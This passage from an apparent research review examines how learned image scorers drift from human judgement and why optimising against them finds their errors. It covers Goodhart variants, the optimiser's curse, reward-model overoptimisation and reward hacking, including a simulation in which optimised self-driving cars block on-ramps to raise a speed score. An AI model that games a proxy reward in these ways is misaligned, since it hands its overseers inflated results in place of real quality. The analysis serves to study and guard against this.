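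TReS is a weaker example of reversal. Its correlation on EvalMi-50K is negative after training on AGIQA-3K (-0.068) and AIGCIQA2023 (-0.130), but both figures are close to zero. It reaches only 0.394 even when trained on EvalMi-50K itself, so it seems poorly suited to that set.

A scorer's correlation with human judgement on AGIQA-3K is a poor predictor of its correlation on EvalMi-50K. MANIQA, LIQE and IPCE are within 0.01 of each other on AGIQA-3K, but their correlations on EvalMi-50K are 0.06, 0.18 and 0.51. Someone who chose a scorer by its published in-domain figure could easily have chosen MANIQA over LIQE, although MANIQA's scores are close to random on newer images.

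Some of the drop may come from differences other than the generators. EvalMi-50K has more complex prompts and different raters, and its training set has more than ten times as many images as AGIQA-3K's. Transfer is imperfect even between the two early sets. IPCE's correlation on AIGCIQA2023 is 0.721 when it is trained on AGIQA-3K, against 0.864 when it is trained on AIGCIQA2023 itself, though 0.721 is still far above its 0.506 on EvalMi-50K. Chen and colleagues developed ACL-IQA, the model that transfers best, so an independent test would be useful.

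People's standards may also change. Li and colleagues argue that the same rating can stand for different levels of quality in different generations of generators, because people judge images against the best they have seen. An image that earned a 4 out of 5 in 2022 might earn a 3 beside the output of a current generator. A scorer trained on the old ratings would then give scores a point too high by the new standard, even if it ranked the images perfectly. Li and colleagues illustrate this drift but do not measure it, which would require asking people today to rate the old images again.

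### Why GenEval marks better generators down

GenEval is well suited to checking for an offset between score and human judgement, because both are the percentage of images that match their prompts. Its detector was trained on COCO photographs, and when GenEval came out, its results matched human annotators' judgements 83% of the time.

Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, checked whether this still held. They generated one image for each of GenEval's 553 prompts with eight generators released between 2022 and 2025. For six of the generators, they made a second set from prompts rewritten to add detail. Three people judged whether each image matched its prompt, giving 23,226 annotations in total, and the majority decided. The table shows the results for the original prompts. The last column is a calculation explained below.

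| Generator | Correct according to people (%) | Correct according to GenEval (%) | Expected from a fixed 17% error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5 | 44.8 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6 | 53.5 | 54 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 75.2 | 69.8 | 67 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 77.0 | 69.6 | 68 |
| Flux.1-dev | 73.1 | 62.9 | 65 |
| Bagel | 87.7 | 78.8 | 75 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 81.4 | 78 |
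| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 75.4 | 78 |

GenEval slightly overrates the oldest generator and underrates all the others, by as much as 17.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. This error is serious because, as Kamath and colleagues note, papers commonly claim progress based on gains of two or three points. With rewritten prompts, people marked at least 94.8% of the images from each of the last four generators as correct. GenEval's prompts had become too easy to distinguish these generators, but their GenEval scores of 79.6 to 87.2 still suggested plenty of room for improvement.

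Kamath and colleagues attribute the growing gap to a change in the images, which look less and less like the ones GenEval was checked on. But a gap of this kind would grow even if GenEval's error rates stayed fixed. Let $h$ be the share of images that are correct according to people, $r$ the share of correct images that GenEval rejects, and $c$ the share of incorrect images that it accepts. The share it marks as correct is then

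$$s = h(1 - r) + (1 - h)c = c + (1 - r - c)\,h.$$

This equation has the same form as the earlier one, with $c$ as the offset and $1 - r - c$ as the slope. If both error rates are 17%, in line with the original 83% agreement, then $s = 0.17 + 0.66h$. When a generator fails more than half the time, wrongly accepted images outnumber wrongly rejected ones, so the score is a little too high. When nearly all the images are correct, almost all the errors are wrong rejections, so the score falls well below the human figure.

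The last column of the table gives this formula's results for the human percentages, and every entry is within four points of what GenEval reported. This check is rough because it assumes an even split between the two kinds of error. Still, it suggests that much of the drift comes from the generators getting better, since GenEval can wrongly reject only correct images, and better generators make more of them.

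Fixed error rates cannot explain everything, however. People put Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image less than a point apart, but Qwen-Image scores six points higher on GenEval. Bagel also scores 3.4 points above Gemini 2.5 Flash Image on GenEval, although people place it 5.4 points below. GenEval must therefore make more mistakes on some generators' images than on others'. This offset differs between kinds of image, and it reverses the comparison between Bagel and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

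Kamath and colleagues give a plausible example of how this arises. In COCO, dining tables usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. When Bagel drew a dining table that did not fit this pattern, the detector labelled it a bench, with a confidence of 0.86, and GenEval counted the dining table as missing. GenEval's rules can also reject a good picture. GenEval works out the positions of two objects from the boxes around them and limits how far the boxes may overlap, so a suitcase drawn properly under a table is likely to fail.

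### Polished images and unpolished photographs

A scorer can also have an offset that lowers the scores of real photographs. HPSv3, the preference model whose training data includes high-quality photographs, seems to have one for photographs that look unpolished. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched AVA, the collection of contest photographs, for pictures with features such as motion blur, film grain and extreme exposure. They assumed these features were deliberate because the photographers had submitted the pictures to a photography site. A language model then checked each picture and wrote two captions for it, one mentioning the style and one describing only the content. This left 2,928 photographs.

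For each photograph, Guo and colleagues generated a clean picture from the content-only caption, then used HPSv3 to score both pictures against the caption that mentioned the style. The clean picture scored 5.90 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15, even though it should have scored lower because it was made without any mention of the style. For photographs with the look of damaged film, the gap was 13.2 points.

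The pictures in each pair differ in whether they are photographed or generated, and also in whether they are rough or clean. A second experiment helps separate these differences by using only generated images. Guo and colleagues had a language model rewrite 300 COCO captions to ask for qualities such as dull colours or poor lighting. They generated one image from each original caption and one from its rewrite, then had each scorer rate both images against the rewritten caption. HPSv3 gave the image generated from the rewritten caption the higher score in 38% of cases, which is worse than guessing. PickScore did so in 85% of cases, and CLIP and BLIP, which were not trained on human preferences, did so in 91% and 97%.

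HPSv3 gives more polished images higher scores even when both images are generated. Smaller and older models interpreted the caption correctly, so difficulty with the caption doesn't fully explain HPSv3's failure. A few of the generators in this experiment had been trained against aesthetic scorers, which may have affected the pairs.

Whether HPSv3 is wrong depends on what its score is meant to predict. The low scores are errors if $h$ is how well an image fits the prompt, but they might be accurate if $h$ is which picture most people would rather look at, because many people may well prefer the clean one. The experiment cannot settle this because nobody asked people to compare the photographs with their clean counterparts. Guo and colleagues accept that such scorers do what their makers intended, but object to that intention. They also point out that HPSv3's makers trained it only on pairs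 for which the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. Pictures that divide opinion would have contributed very little to its training.

Guo and colleagues state that real images are not out of distribution for HPSv3, since it was trained on some. That is true of photographs in general, but the high-quality photographs in its training set were selected with an aesthetic predictor, so grainy or deliberately blurred ones may have been rare enough to be out of distribution for HPSv3.

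HPSv3 also gives paintings low scores. Guo and colleagues used it to score about 10,000 of them and found an average of 5.86, which would have placed tenth out of 12 on HPSv3's own leaderboard of image generators in August 2025. Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23. Again, there are no human ratings to check these scores against.

### Whether newer vision-language judges solve the problem

Large vision-language models might cope better with new generators than a detector trained on COCO, because they were trained on far more kinds of picture. ELIQ's results give this some support, as does a check by Guo and colleagues on Qwen3-VL-235B, which they used to decide which image of a pair better matched the rewritten caption. The model's answers agreed well with human ones, with a weighted kappa of 0.80 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

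Other results are much less encouraging. Chen and colleagues tested DeQA and Q-Insight, two quality scorers based on vision-language models, without retraining them. Both had correlations with human ratings of about 0.76 on AGIQA-3K and 0.80 on AIGCIQA2023. On AIGIQA-20K, which contains images from 15 generators, the correlations fell to 0.48 for DeQA and 0.54 for Q-Insight. Several scorers trained on that set exceeded 0.85.

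General-purpose models did worse still on a more open-ended task. In *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks*, Ge, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected prompts from social media posts about GPT-4o's image generator, such as a request for a receipt with a given total. For 200 of these prompts, five expert raters ranked the output of eight image models, and three vision-language models scored the same images. Kendall's rank correlation with the experts was 0.117 for GPT-4o, 0.083 for Gemini 2.0 and 0.045 for Qwen2.5-VL. The Qwen2.5-VL correlation was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Leaving ties aside, a correlation of 0.117 means that the model and the experts put about 56% of the pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

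The experts did not agree very closely among themselves, either. Ge and colleagues report a concordance of 0.49, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. With five raters, that corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of about 0.36 between two experts. Kendall's coefficient is usually lower than Spearman's for the same data, so no judge could have scored very high on this test. Even so, the three models predicted the experts' rankings much less well than one expert's ranking would predict another's. Newer models have since superseded all three and may do better, but the result is a good reason to be wary of assuming that a capable model is a good judge of images, particularly when the question is as loose as which picture is best.

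The most direct evidence on drift comes from Kamath and colleagues, who computed VQAScore with three versions of the same family of models, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. VQAScore is the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the image shows the prompt. Each version separated correct from incorrect images well for generators that were already out when it was released, and increasingly badly for later ones. The decline starts later for the newer versions, so the age of the scoring model seems to matter. Newer generators might also make subtler mistakes that are harder for any judge to catch, but that alone would not explain why the decline starts at different times.

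GenEval 2 proposes asking simpler questions as a remedy. It has 800 prompts, each with three to ten items to check, such as an object, a number, a colour or a position. Half of its 40 objects are not in COCO. Its scoring method, Soft-TIFA, asks a vision-language model one question per item and takes the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the right answers. With Qwen3-VL as the model, a correct image scored higher than an incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore. Soft-TIFA's performance also declined less on generators released after the judge model.

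But this figure too measures only order, so it doesn't show whether scores are too high, and Soft-TIFA's are well above human judgement. People judged that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got every item right in 31.0% of the images they checked, while its Soft-TIFA score is 44.6. The scores for the other seven generators are also too high, by between 2.7 and 8.5 points. Soft-TIFA takes the geometric mean of the item probabilities, which tends to produce scores that are too high. Suppose an image has five items, and the model gives four of them a probability of 1 and the fifth a probability of 0.1. People would very probably count the image as a failure, but its geometric mean is $0.1^{1/5}$, or 0.63.

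The scores still rank the generators in nearly the same order as people did, with only Flux.1-dev clearly out of place. Readers can therefore use Soft-TIFA with some confidence to find the best generator, but not to tell how often a generator succeeds. Kamath and colleagues also warn that Soft-TIFA may drift as VQAScore did once generators change enough.

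## Why an optimiser tends to find a scorer's errors

A scorer that does fairly well on ordinary generated images can do much worse on images chosen for their high scores. An image can score highly because people would rate it highly or because the scorer overrates it, and a procedure that uses only the score cannot distinguish the two. Selecting for higher scores therefore tends to yield more overrated images.

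### The argument and its premises

The argument rests on three claims:

1. The scorer makes larger errors on images unlike those it learned from.
2. The optimiser can reach such images.
3. The optimiser goes by the score alone, whether quality or error produced it.

If all three hold, and some of the errors raise the score, then error makes up a larger share of the score as selection tightens. The images can still improve, but by less than their scores suggest.

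At least some scorers make larger errors on unfamiliar images, as LIQE's poor results on newer generators showed. Best-of-N, by definition, selects images by score alone, and a search that follows gradients also uses only the score. If the score is quality plus error, its gradient is the gradient of quality plus the gradient of error, so the search follows both. If brightening the colours would raise the error by 0.3 and repairing a hand would raise the quality by 0.1, the search will mostly brighten the colours.

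Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the same process in language models in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They argue that strong optimisation pushes a model's output into regions where the scorer had little training data, and that superficial features are often easier to produce than real improvements. They propose this as a single hypothesis to explain many reported cases, so it needs support from experiments that measure quality separately from the score.

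### A pool with two kinds of image

A numerical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that human quality $h$ has a normal distribution among a generator's images, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the score is $h$ plus an error that averages zero. The error has a standard deviation of 0.3 for the 90% of images that are familiar to the scorer and 1.5 for the 10% that are unfamiliar. Quality has the same distribution in both groups.

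Over the whole pool, the correlation between score and quality is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.9 \times 0.3^2 + 0.1 \times 1.5^2}} \approx 0.875.$$

Anyone who tested this scorer on random images from the pool would probably be happy with it. The table shows the effect of keeping only the images above a given score.

| Images kept | Share of the pool | Share that is unfamiliar | Average score | Average quality |
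|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Score above 1 | 18% | 16% | 1.65 | 1.30 |
| Score above 2 | 3.8% | 35% | 2.58 | 1.75 |
| Score above 3 | 0.66% | 72% | 3.63 | 1.67 |
| Score above 4 | 0.14% | 96% | 4.61 | 1.53 |

Unfamiliar images make up a tenth of the pool but about 72% of the images that score above 3. Their scores are more spread out, so 4.8% of them pass that threshold, compared with 0.2% of the familiar images. They are therefore about 24 times as likely to pass, which more than offsets the fact that they are nine times rarer.

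A high score also means less when the image is unfamiliar. For normal error, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula that here reduces to

$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid s] = \frac{s}{1 + \sigma_e^2},$$

where $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the error. At a score of 3, the expected quality is $3/1.09 = 2.75$ for a familiar image and $3/3.25 = 0.92$ for an unfamiliar one.

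Error accounts for about a fifth of the average score among images scoring above 1, and more than half among those scoring above 3. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the images kept peaks between 2 and 3, then falls because mediocre unfamiliar images displace good familiar ones. A perfect scorer that kept the same 0.66% of the pool would have reached an average quality of about 2.8 instead of 1.67.

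In this example, average quality eventually rises again, to 1.71 among images scoring above 5 and 1.99 among those scoring above 6. Nearly all images scoring above 4 are unfamiliar, so raising the threshold further selects the better ones among them. But only about one image in 23,000 scores above 6, and the recovery depends on the errors being normally distributed and unrelated to quality.

### Only upward errors attract the search

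If the scorer also underrates every unfamiliar image by 2 points, it becomes less accurate but safer to optimise. The share of unfamiliar images among those scoring above 3 falls from 72% to about 13%, and the average quality of all images scoring above 3 rises from 1.67 to 2.86. If the scorer instead overrates unfamiliar images by 2 points, they make up 94% of those scoring above 3, and average quality drops to 0.80.

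The direction of an error therefore matters as much as its size. GenEval's wrong rejections and HPSv3's low scores for unpolished photographs are downward errors, so an optimiser that uses either scorer will tend to avoid such images. The output may lack some images that people would have liked, but these errors do not fill it with overrated ones.

Even if a scorer underrates unfamiliar images on average, it may greatly overrate a few of them, and a strong enough search can find those few.

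### Objections to the premises

However, scorers may generalise better than their rated training images suggest, because many build on the general-purpose features of CLIP or a large vision-language model. If these features reduced the error on unfamiliar images from 1.5 to 0.6 in the example, unfamiliar images would make up only 22% of the images scoring above 3, and average quality above that score would be 2.91. Good generalisation can therefore remove most of the problem, even if the scorer's error is still twice as large on unfamiliar images as on familiar ones.

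Whether a particular scorer transfers this well has to be tested. Good features don't guarantee it, because the scorer must also learn how much weight to give each feature. A network might detect a dog's fifth leg but not lower the score for it, because none of the rated photographs showed such a dog.

A generator confines the search to plausible images, so the optimised images will rarely look like the fooling images that fill a picture with noise. But an image can be ordinary for the generator and still unfamiliar to the scorer, like a tenth of the pool in the example.

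Confinement helps if it makes unfamiliar images rare. If they made up 1% of the pool instead of 10%, they would be 19% of images scoring above 3. But they would still be 68% of those scoring above 4, so making them rare mainly delays the problem until scores are higher. Fine-tuning weakens the objection further because it changes which images the generator is likely to produce.

Scores may also saturate. If a scorer cannot output more than 10, the search cannot raise the score beyond that. But an image that scores 10 may still be bad, just as a fooling image can get a near-certain label without showing anything recognisable.

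Saturation can even make things worse if it affects only familiar images. If no familiar image in the example could score above 2.9, every image above 3 would be unfamiliar. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*. They generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest score differed from prompt to prompt, so they argue that training every prompt towards the same target encourages shortcuts on some of them. For example, if good pictures of an empty room reach only 6, an image for that prompt can reach a target of 9 only through the scorer's error.

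The strongest objection to this argument is that light optimisation may be safe, as it is in the example. The best of 16 images typically falls at the 94th percentile, a score of about 1.75, where average quality is still rising. This is consistent with the argument, which concerns what happens as selection tightens. But how much optimisation is safe depends on how the scorer's errors are distributed, which can't be determined from the scores alone. People have to judge images produced at several strengths of optimisation.

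### The optimiser's curse

The chosen image would tend to be somewhat worse than its score suggests even if every image resembled those the scorer was trained on. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies decisions in which someone estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Even when each estimate is right on average, the chosen option's estimate tends to be too high, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its value is overestimated.

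In a simple case, three options all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The average rises to 1.77 with 16 options and 2.51 with 100.

The optimizer's curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), Smith and Winkler report that when the true values are 1 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are 3 apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error. Best-of-N could easily be near the high-disappointment end of this range, because images that one generator makes for one prompt are often similar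 in quality.

The curse explains why high scores overestimate quality, but not why quality would fall as scores rise. If all the errors come from one normal distribution, higher scores always go with higher expected quality. The usual correction pulls each estimate towards the average, and pulls noisier estimates further. In the two-population example, it divides the score by 1.09 for familiar images and by 3.25 for unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar image with a score of 3 then ranks level with a familiar one that scores just over 1, and choosing the highest corrected score avoids the fall in quality. But the correction requires knowing which images are unfamiliar and how large the errors on them are, and we can't learn either from a scorer's record on its own training data.

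### Which variant of Goodhart's law applies

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms it covers in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

| Variant | What goes wrong | A possible case with images |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting on a noisy measure also selects for the noise | The best of 16 similar portraits owes part of its score to luck |
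| Extremal | Selection moves to a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds | The optimiser sharpens images far beyond anything in the scorer's training data |
| Causal | Changing the measure does not change the goal, although the two were correlated | Careful photographers use richer colours, but adding colour to a careless photograph doesn't make it careful |
| Adversarial | Another agent with different goals exploits the measure | A company tunes its generator to the scorer behind a public leaderboard |

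The extremal variant fits the argument about unfamiliar images best. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two cases. In model insufficiency, the measure is a simplification that works only in the range where people collected data. For example, a straight line can fit a gentle curve well over a short range and miss it badly further out. In a change of regime, the relation between the measure and the goal changes beyond some boundary. Their example is an instrument that reads too low when the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for.

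Both model insufficiency and a change of regime can affect an image scorer. Model insufficiency would occur if sharper images always got higher ratings in the training photographs, but people disliked images sharper than any of those photographs. A change of regime could occur when duplicated limbs appear, because the features that used to indicate a well-composed figure no longer do.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the regressional and extremal variants to that between interpolation and extrapolation. The shrinking described above corrects regressional error fairly easily. Extremal error is harder to anticipate, because the scorer behaves differently outside the range where anyone has checked it. The causal variant may often accompany extremal error, particularly when an optimiser edits images instead of choosing among them. For example, raising an image's saturation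 could take it outside the training data without improving it.

### When extreme selection gains nothing

How misleading the score becomes under very strong optimisation depends on how often the scorer makes enormous errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is huge, it is usually because one of them is huge. With normally distributed errors, which have light tails, a very high score usually reflects some of both quality and error.

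*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves what this implies for selection above a threshold when the score is quality plus an independent error. If the error has a heavy tail and the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter, then as the threshold rises, the expected quality of the selected images returns to the average of the whole pool, the same as picking images at random. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit. This is why quality recovers above a score of 4 in the two-population example.

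*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) concludes that when quality and error both follow power laws and the error has the thicker tail, score and quality become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring items.

Whether the scorer's errors are independent of quality also matters a great deal. Kwa and colleagues describe a scorer that is perfect except on middling items, those with quality between -1 and 1, where its errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, and their tails are light. Yet at very high thresholds, nearly all the selected items are middling, because an error of 5 on one of them is more common than a true quality of 5. They give the limit of expected quality as 0, but it should be 1, because a middling item of quality 1 needs less error to pass than one of quality 0, and this advantage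 grows with the threshold. With either limit, selecting for higher scores can stop improving quality even when the scorer is right on average at every level of quality.

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which score text, to find out which kind of tail occurs in practice. One model's scores for 16,000 language model outputs looked approximately normal, but its scores for 30,000 random strings were more ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't guarantee them. The experiment also did not cover image scorers. Kwa and colleagues think that error and quality are probably not independent in real reward models.

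The suggested remedy is a bounded or light-tailed score. Many image scorers already have bounded scores, since they output a probability or a predicted rating on a fixed scale. A bound rules out the runaway case, but it doesn't answer the objection about saturation, because an overrated image can still reach the top of the scale.

### How far an optimiser moves from the generator

The strength of an optimiser is hard to compare across methods, because 16 candidates and 16 steps of fine-tuning are different things. A common measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised images and the generator's original ones:

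$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Here $Q(x)$ is the probability that the original generator makes image $x$, and $P(x)$ is the probability of making the same image after optimisation. The divergence is zero if optimisation hasn't changed these probabilities. Its unit is the nat when natural logarithms are used.

Best-of-N has a simple formula. Let $u$ be the share of the generator's images that score lower than a given image. Choosing the best of N makes that image $N u^{N-1}$ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the chosen images gives

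$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

This is exact if no two images can have the same score, and an upper bound otherwise. It is about 1.8 nats for $N = 16$ and about 5.9 nats for $N = 1{,}000$. Doubling a large $N$ adds about 0.7 nats.

During fine-tuning, developers often subtract a multiple of the divergence from the score to keep the generator close to its original state. How well this works depends on the upper tail of the scores on the original generator's outputs. Kwa and colleagues prove that, if this tail is heavy, the optimiser can make the average score arbitrarily high with a divergence close to zero, by making a few extremely overrated outputs slightly more common. If the tail is light, a small divergence allows only a small rise in the average score.

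Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a different divergence, which penalises rare images more heavily:

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} - 1\right].$$

Reward hacking can be defined as optimising a score that correlates with true quality on the original outputs, with the result that quality ends up lower than it was originally. The selected images in the two-population example never meet this demanding definition, because their average quality always stays above 0.

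If $r$ is the correlation on the original outputs, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta h \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta s - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\Delta s$ and $\Delta h$ are the rises in average score and average quality, each in standard deviations of the original outputs. The gain in score counts only to the extent that it exceeds a penalty for moving away from those outputs, and the penalty is smaller if the correlation is stronger.

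For best-of-N, $\chi^2 = (N-1)^2/(2N-1)$. For a scorer with $r = 0.875$ and normally distributed scores, choosing the best of 16 raises the average score by 1.77. Here $\chi^2$ is 7.3 and the penalty is 1.30, so quality must rise by at least 0.53. Choosing the best of 100 raises the score by 2.51, but the penalty is 3.40, so the bound is negative and doesn't guarantee that quality rises at all. The bound is cautious. If score and quality followed a joint normal distribution, quality would rise by 1.55 for the best of 16 and by 2.19 for the best of 100.

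The correlation in this formula must be measured on the original generator's images. Even a very high correlation on photographs is no substitute. The formula also requires that the original generator could have produced every image the optimised one can make. Best-of-N always meets this condition, but its $\chi^2$ grows roughly in proportion to N, so the formula soon stops giving a useful guarantee as N increases.

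Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in several simulations. In one, a few self-driving cars had to improve the flow of traffic and were scored on average speed. With human-like driving, higher speed went with shorter journeys. After optimisation, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway sped up while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. In a test with a language model, the score from a larger reward model stood in for true quality. Optimisation without a penalty lowered that score from 16.37 to 9.16. With a penalty for moving away from the original model, it rose slightly, to 16.94 with a $\chi^2$ penalty and 16.81 with a Kullback-Leibler penalty.

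Engineers face the same difficulty in offline optimisation. For example, they might fit a surrogate model to a fixed table of proteins with measured activity, then use its predictions to search for a better protein without further laboratory tests. A learned image scorer is a surrogate of this kind, trained on human ratings instead of laboratory measurements. One remedy is conservative training, which finds inputs with high predictions and lowers those predictions where the data do not support them. This shifts errors on unfamiliar inputs towards underestimates, which do much less harm in the two-population example.

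### The rise-then-fall curve in language models

The best-known measurements of how quality changes under optimisation come from text. Measuring quality over a wide range of optimisation strengths would have required too many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model and recorded how the gold model scored its answers.

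The gold score first rose and then fell, while the score that they were optimising kept going up. With $d$ for the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where RL stands for reinforcement learning, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $N = 60{,}000$.

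According to the best-of-N formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. If the peak came at $N = 16$, for example, the entire gain in gold score would be gone at about $N = 4{,}200$.

With larger reward models and more training data, the gold score rose higher and fell later or more gently. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model started at a higher quality, but its gold score peaked at almost the same point. Adding a divergence penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, so it worked much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

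Reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-N for the same change in the gold score. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the optimised score. They conclude that divergence is useful for comparing different amounts of optimisation with one method, but not for comparing methods. A generator can change in ways that affect neither score, and a small change aimed at a weakness of the scorer can have a large effect.

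Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in quality to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers win throughout a reward model's training data, the model continues to reward length after it has stopped helping. They rule out regressional error as the sole cause because normally distributed noise would never make quality fall. But noise alone can make quality fall if it is larger on some items than on others, as in the two-population example. They acknowledge that the noise might not fit their assumptions.

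The gold score is a model's output, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. The gold model and the small ones also share an architecture, so they may make some of the same errors, and the experiment would then understate the fall that people would see. Image scorers may follow a different curve, or the same curve with different constants. But image scores also diverged when Ba and colleagues trained a generator on CLIP's score alone. CLIP's score rose by 7.3% in 400 steps, while two preference scores fell by 2.8% and 4.4%.

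## Human tests of images optimised for scorers trained on photographs

Gao and colleagues measured the fall in quality using another model's score. For images, several research groups have shown the optimised pictures to people or animals and measured the response. The results vary considerably. Pictures optimised for memorability became easier to recognise, while pictures optimised for some well-regarded quality measures looked worse than pictures optimised for a much simpler one.

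### The memory test in *GANalyze*

Goetschalckx and colleagues trained their direction $\theta$ on target changes in MemNet's score between -0.5 and 0.5, but tested it over a smaller range. They generated 1,500 seed images from two random starting points for each of 750 of BigGAN's object classes. They made five versions of each seed, with $\alpha$ at -0.2, -0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, where 0 leaves the seed unchanged.

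The memory game was much like the one used to collect MemNet's training data, with online workers spotting repeats in a series of 215 images. Sixty of the images were targets, which reappeared after 34 to 139 others. Some of the remaining images reappeared almost at once, to catch workers who weren't paying attention. No worker saw two versions of the same seed, so nobody could mistake an altered image for the original. About three workers responded to each image, giving roughly 4,740 responses at each value of $\alpha$.

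The hit rate, the share of repeats that workers recognised, rose with every step of $\alpha$. Goetschalckx and colleagues fitted a regression in which the log-odds of recognition rose by 1.92 per unit of $\alpha$ (95% confidence interval 1.71 to 2.12). The log-odds are $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability that a worker recognises the repeat. (The paper's text gives the rise as 0.19 for every 0.01 of $\alpha$, but a coefficient of 1.92 implies 0.19 for every 0.1.) With only three responses per image, the experiment can show an average effect but not which pictures lacked it.

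People might have remembered the altered pictures better because generation faults made them look odd. To check this, Goetschalckx and colleagues showed other workers a generated image beside a photograph of the same class for 1.6 seconds and asked which was generated. The value of $\alpha$ had no detectable effect on accuracy (the estimate was -0.08 in log-odds per unit of $\alpha$, with an interval of -0.33 to 0.18). Even at the ends of that interval, accuracy would change by only about three percentage points over the whole tested range, so visible faults probably explain little of the gain in memory.

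### Comparing the rise in score with the rise in recognition

Between $\alpha = -0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the optimiser's target score rose by 0.4. MemNet's score rose by 0.68 per unit of $\alpha$, or about 0.27 over this range. The log-odds of recognition rose by about 0.77, so the odds roughly doubled.

The number of percentage points this adds to the hit rate depends on the starting hit rate. The table shows the increase for four assumed hit rates on the unaltered seeds, calculated from the regression coefficient rather than measured.

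| Assumed hit rate at $\alpha = 0$ | Implied hit rate at -0.2 | Implied hit rate at 0.2 | Rise in hit rate | Rise in MemNet's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

MemNet's score is meant to predict a hit rate, so if it were perfectly calibrated, the score and the hit rate would have risen by the same amount. On these assumptions, recognition improved by 45% to 70% of the predicted amount. The gain is real, but reporting the score alone would have overstated it considerably.

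The two scales are not strictly comparable, however. Khosla and colleagues corrected MemNet's training scores to a common delay, and their game mixed many kinds of picture, whereas every image in this game came from BigGAN. Pictures from one generator may be harder to tell apart, which could shrink the differences in how well people remember them. The regression is also a mixed-effects model, so it estimates the change within a group, such as the versions of one seed. Such estimates usually exceed the change in the pooled hit rate, so the table may slightly overstate that change.

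A higher hit rate could also reflect a greater readiness to press the key rather than better memory. Some pictures might feel familiar even on first sight. Goetschalckx and colleagues excluded workers who made too many false alarms, but they report only hits for the different values of $\alpha$.

### Why the memorability search worked

The search stayed close to images that MemNet could plausibly handle. The class label was fixed, so the subject of an image, such as a cheeseburger, stayed the same. BigGAN had been trained on ImageNet photographs, and the tested steps were small.

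Using one direction for every seed probably helped too, because it limited the search to scoring errors that many pictures share, rather than any quirk that raises the score of a single picture. Those shared errors were evidently not large enough here to cancel the gain.

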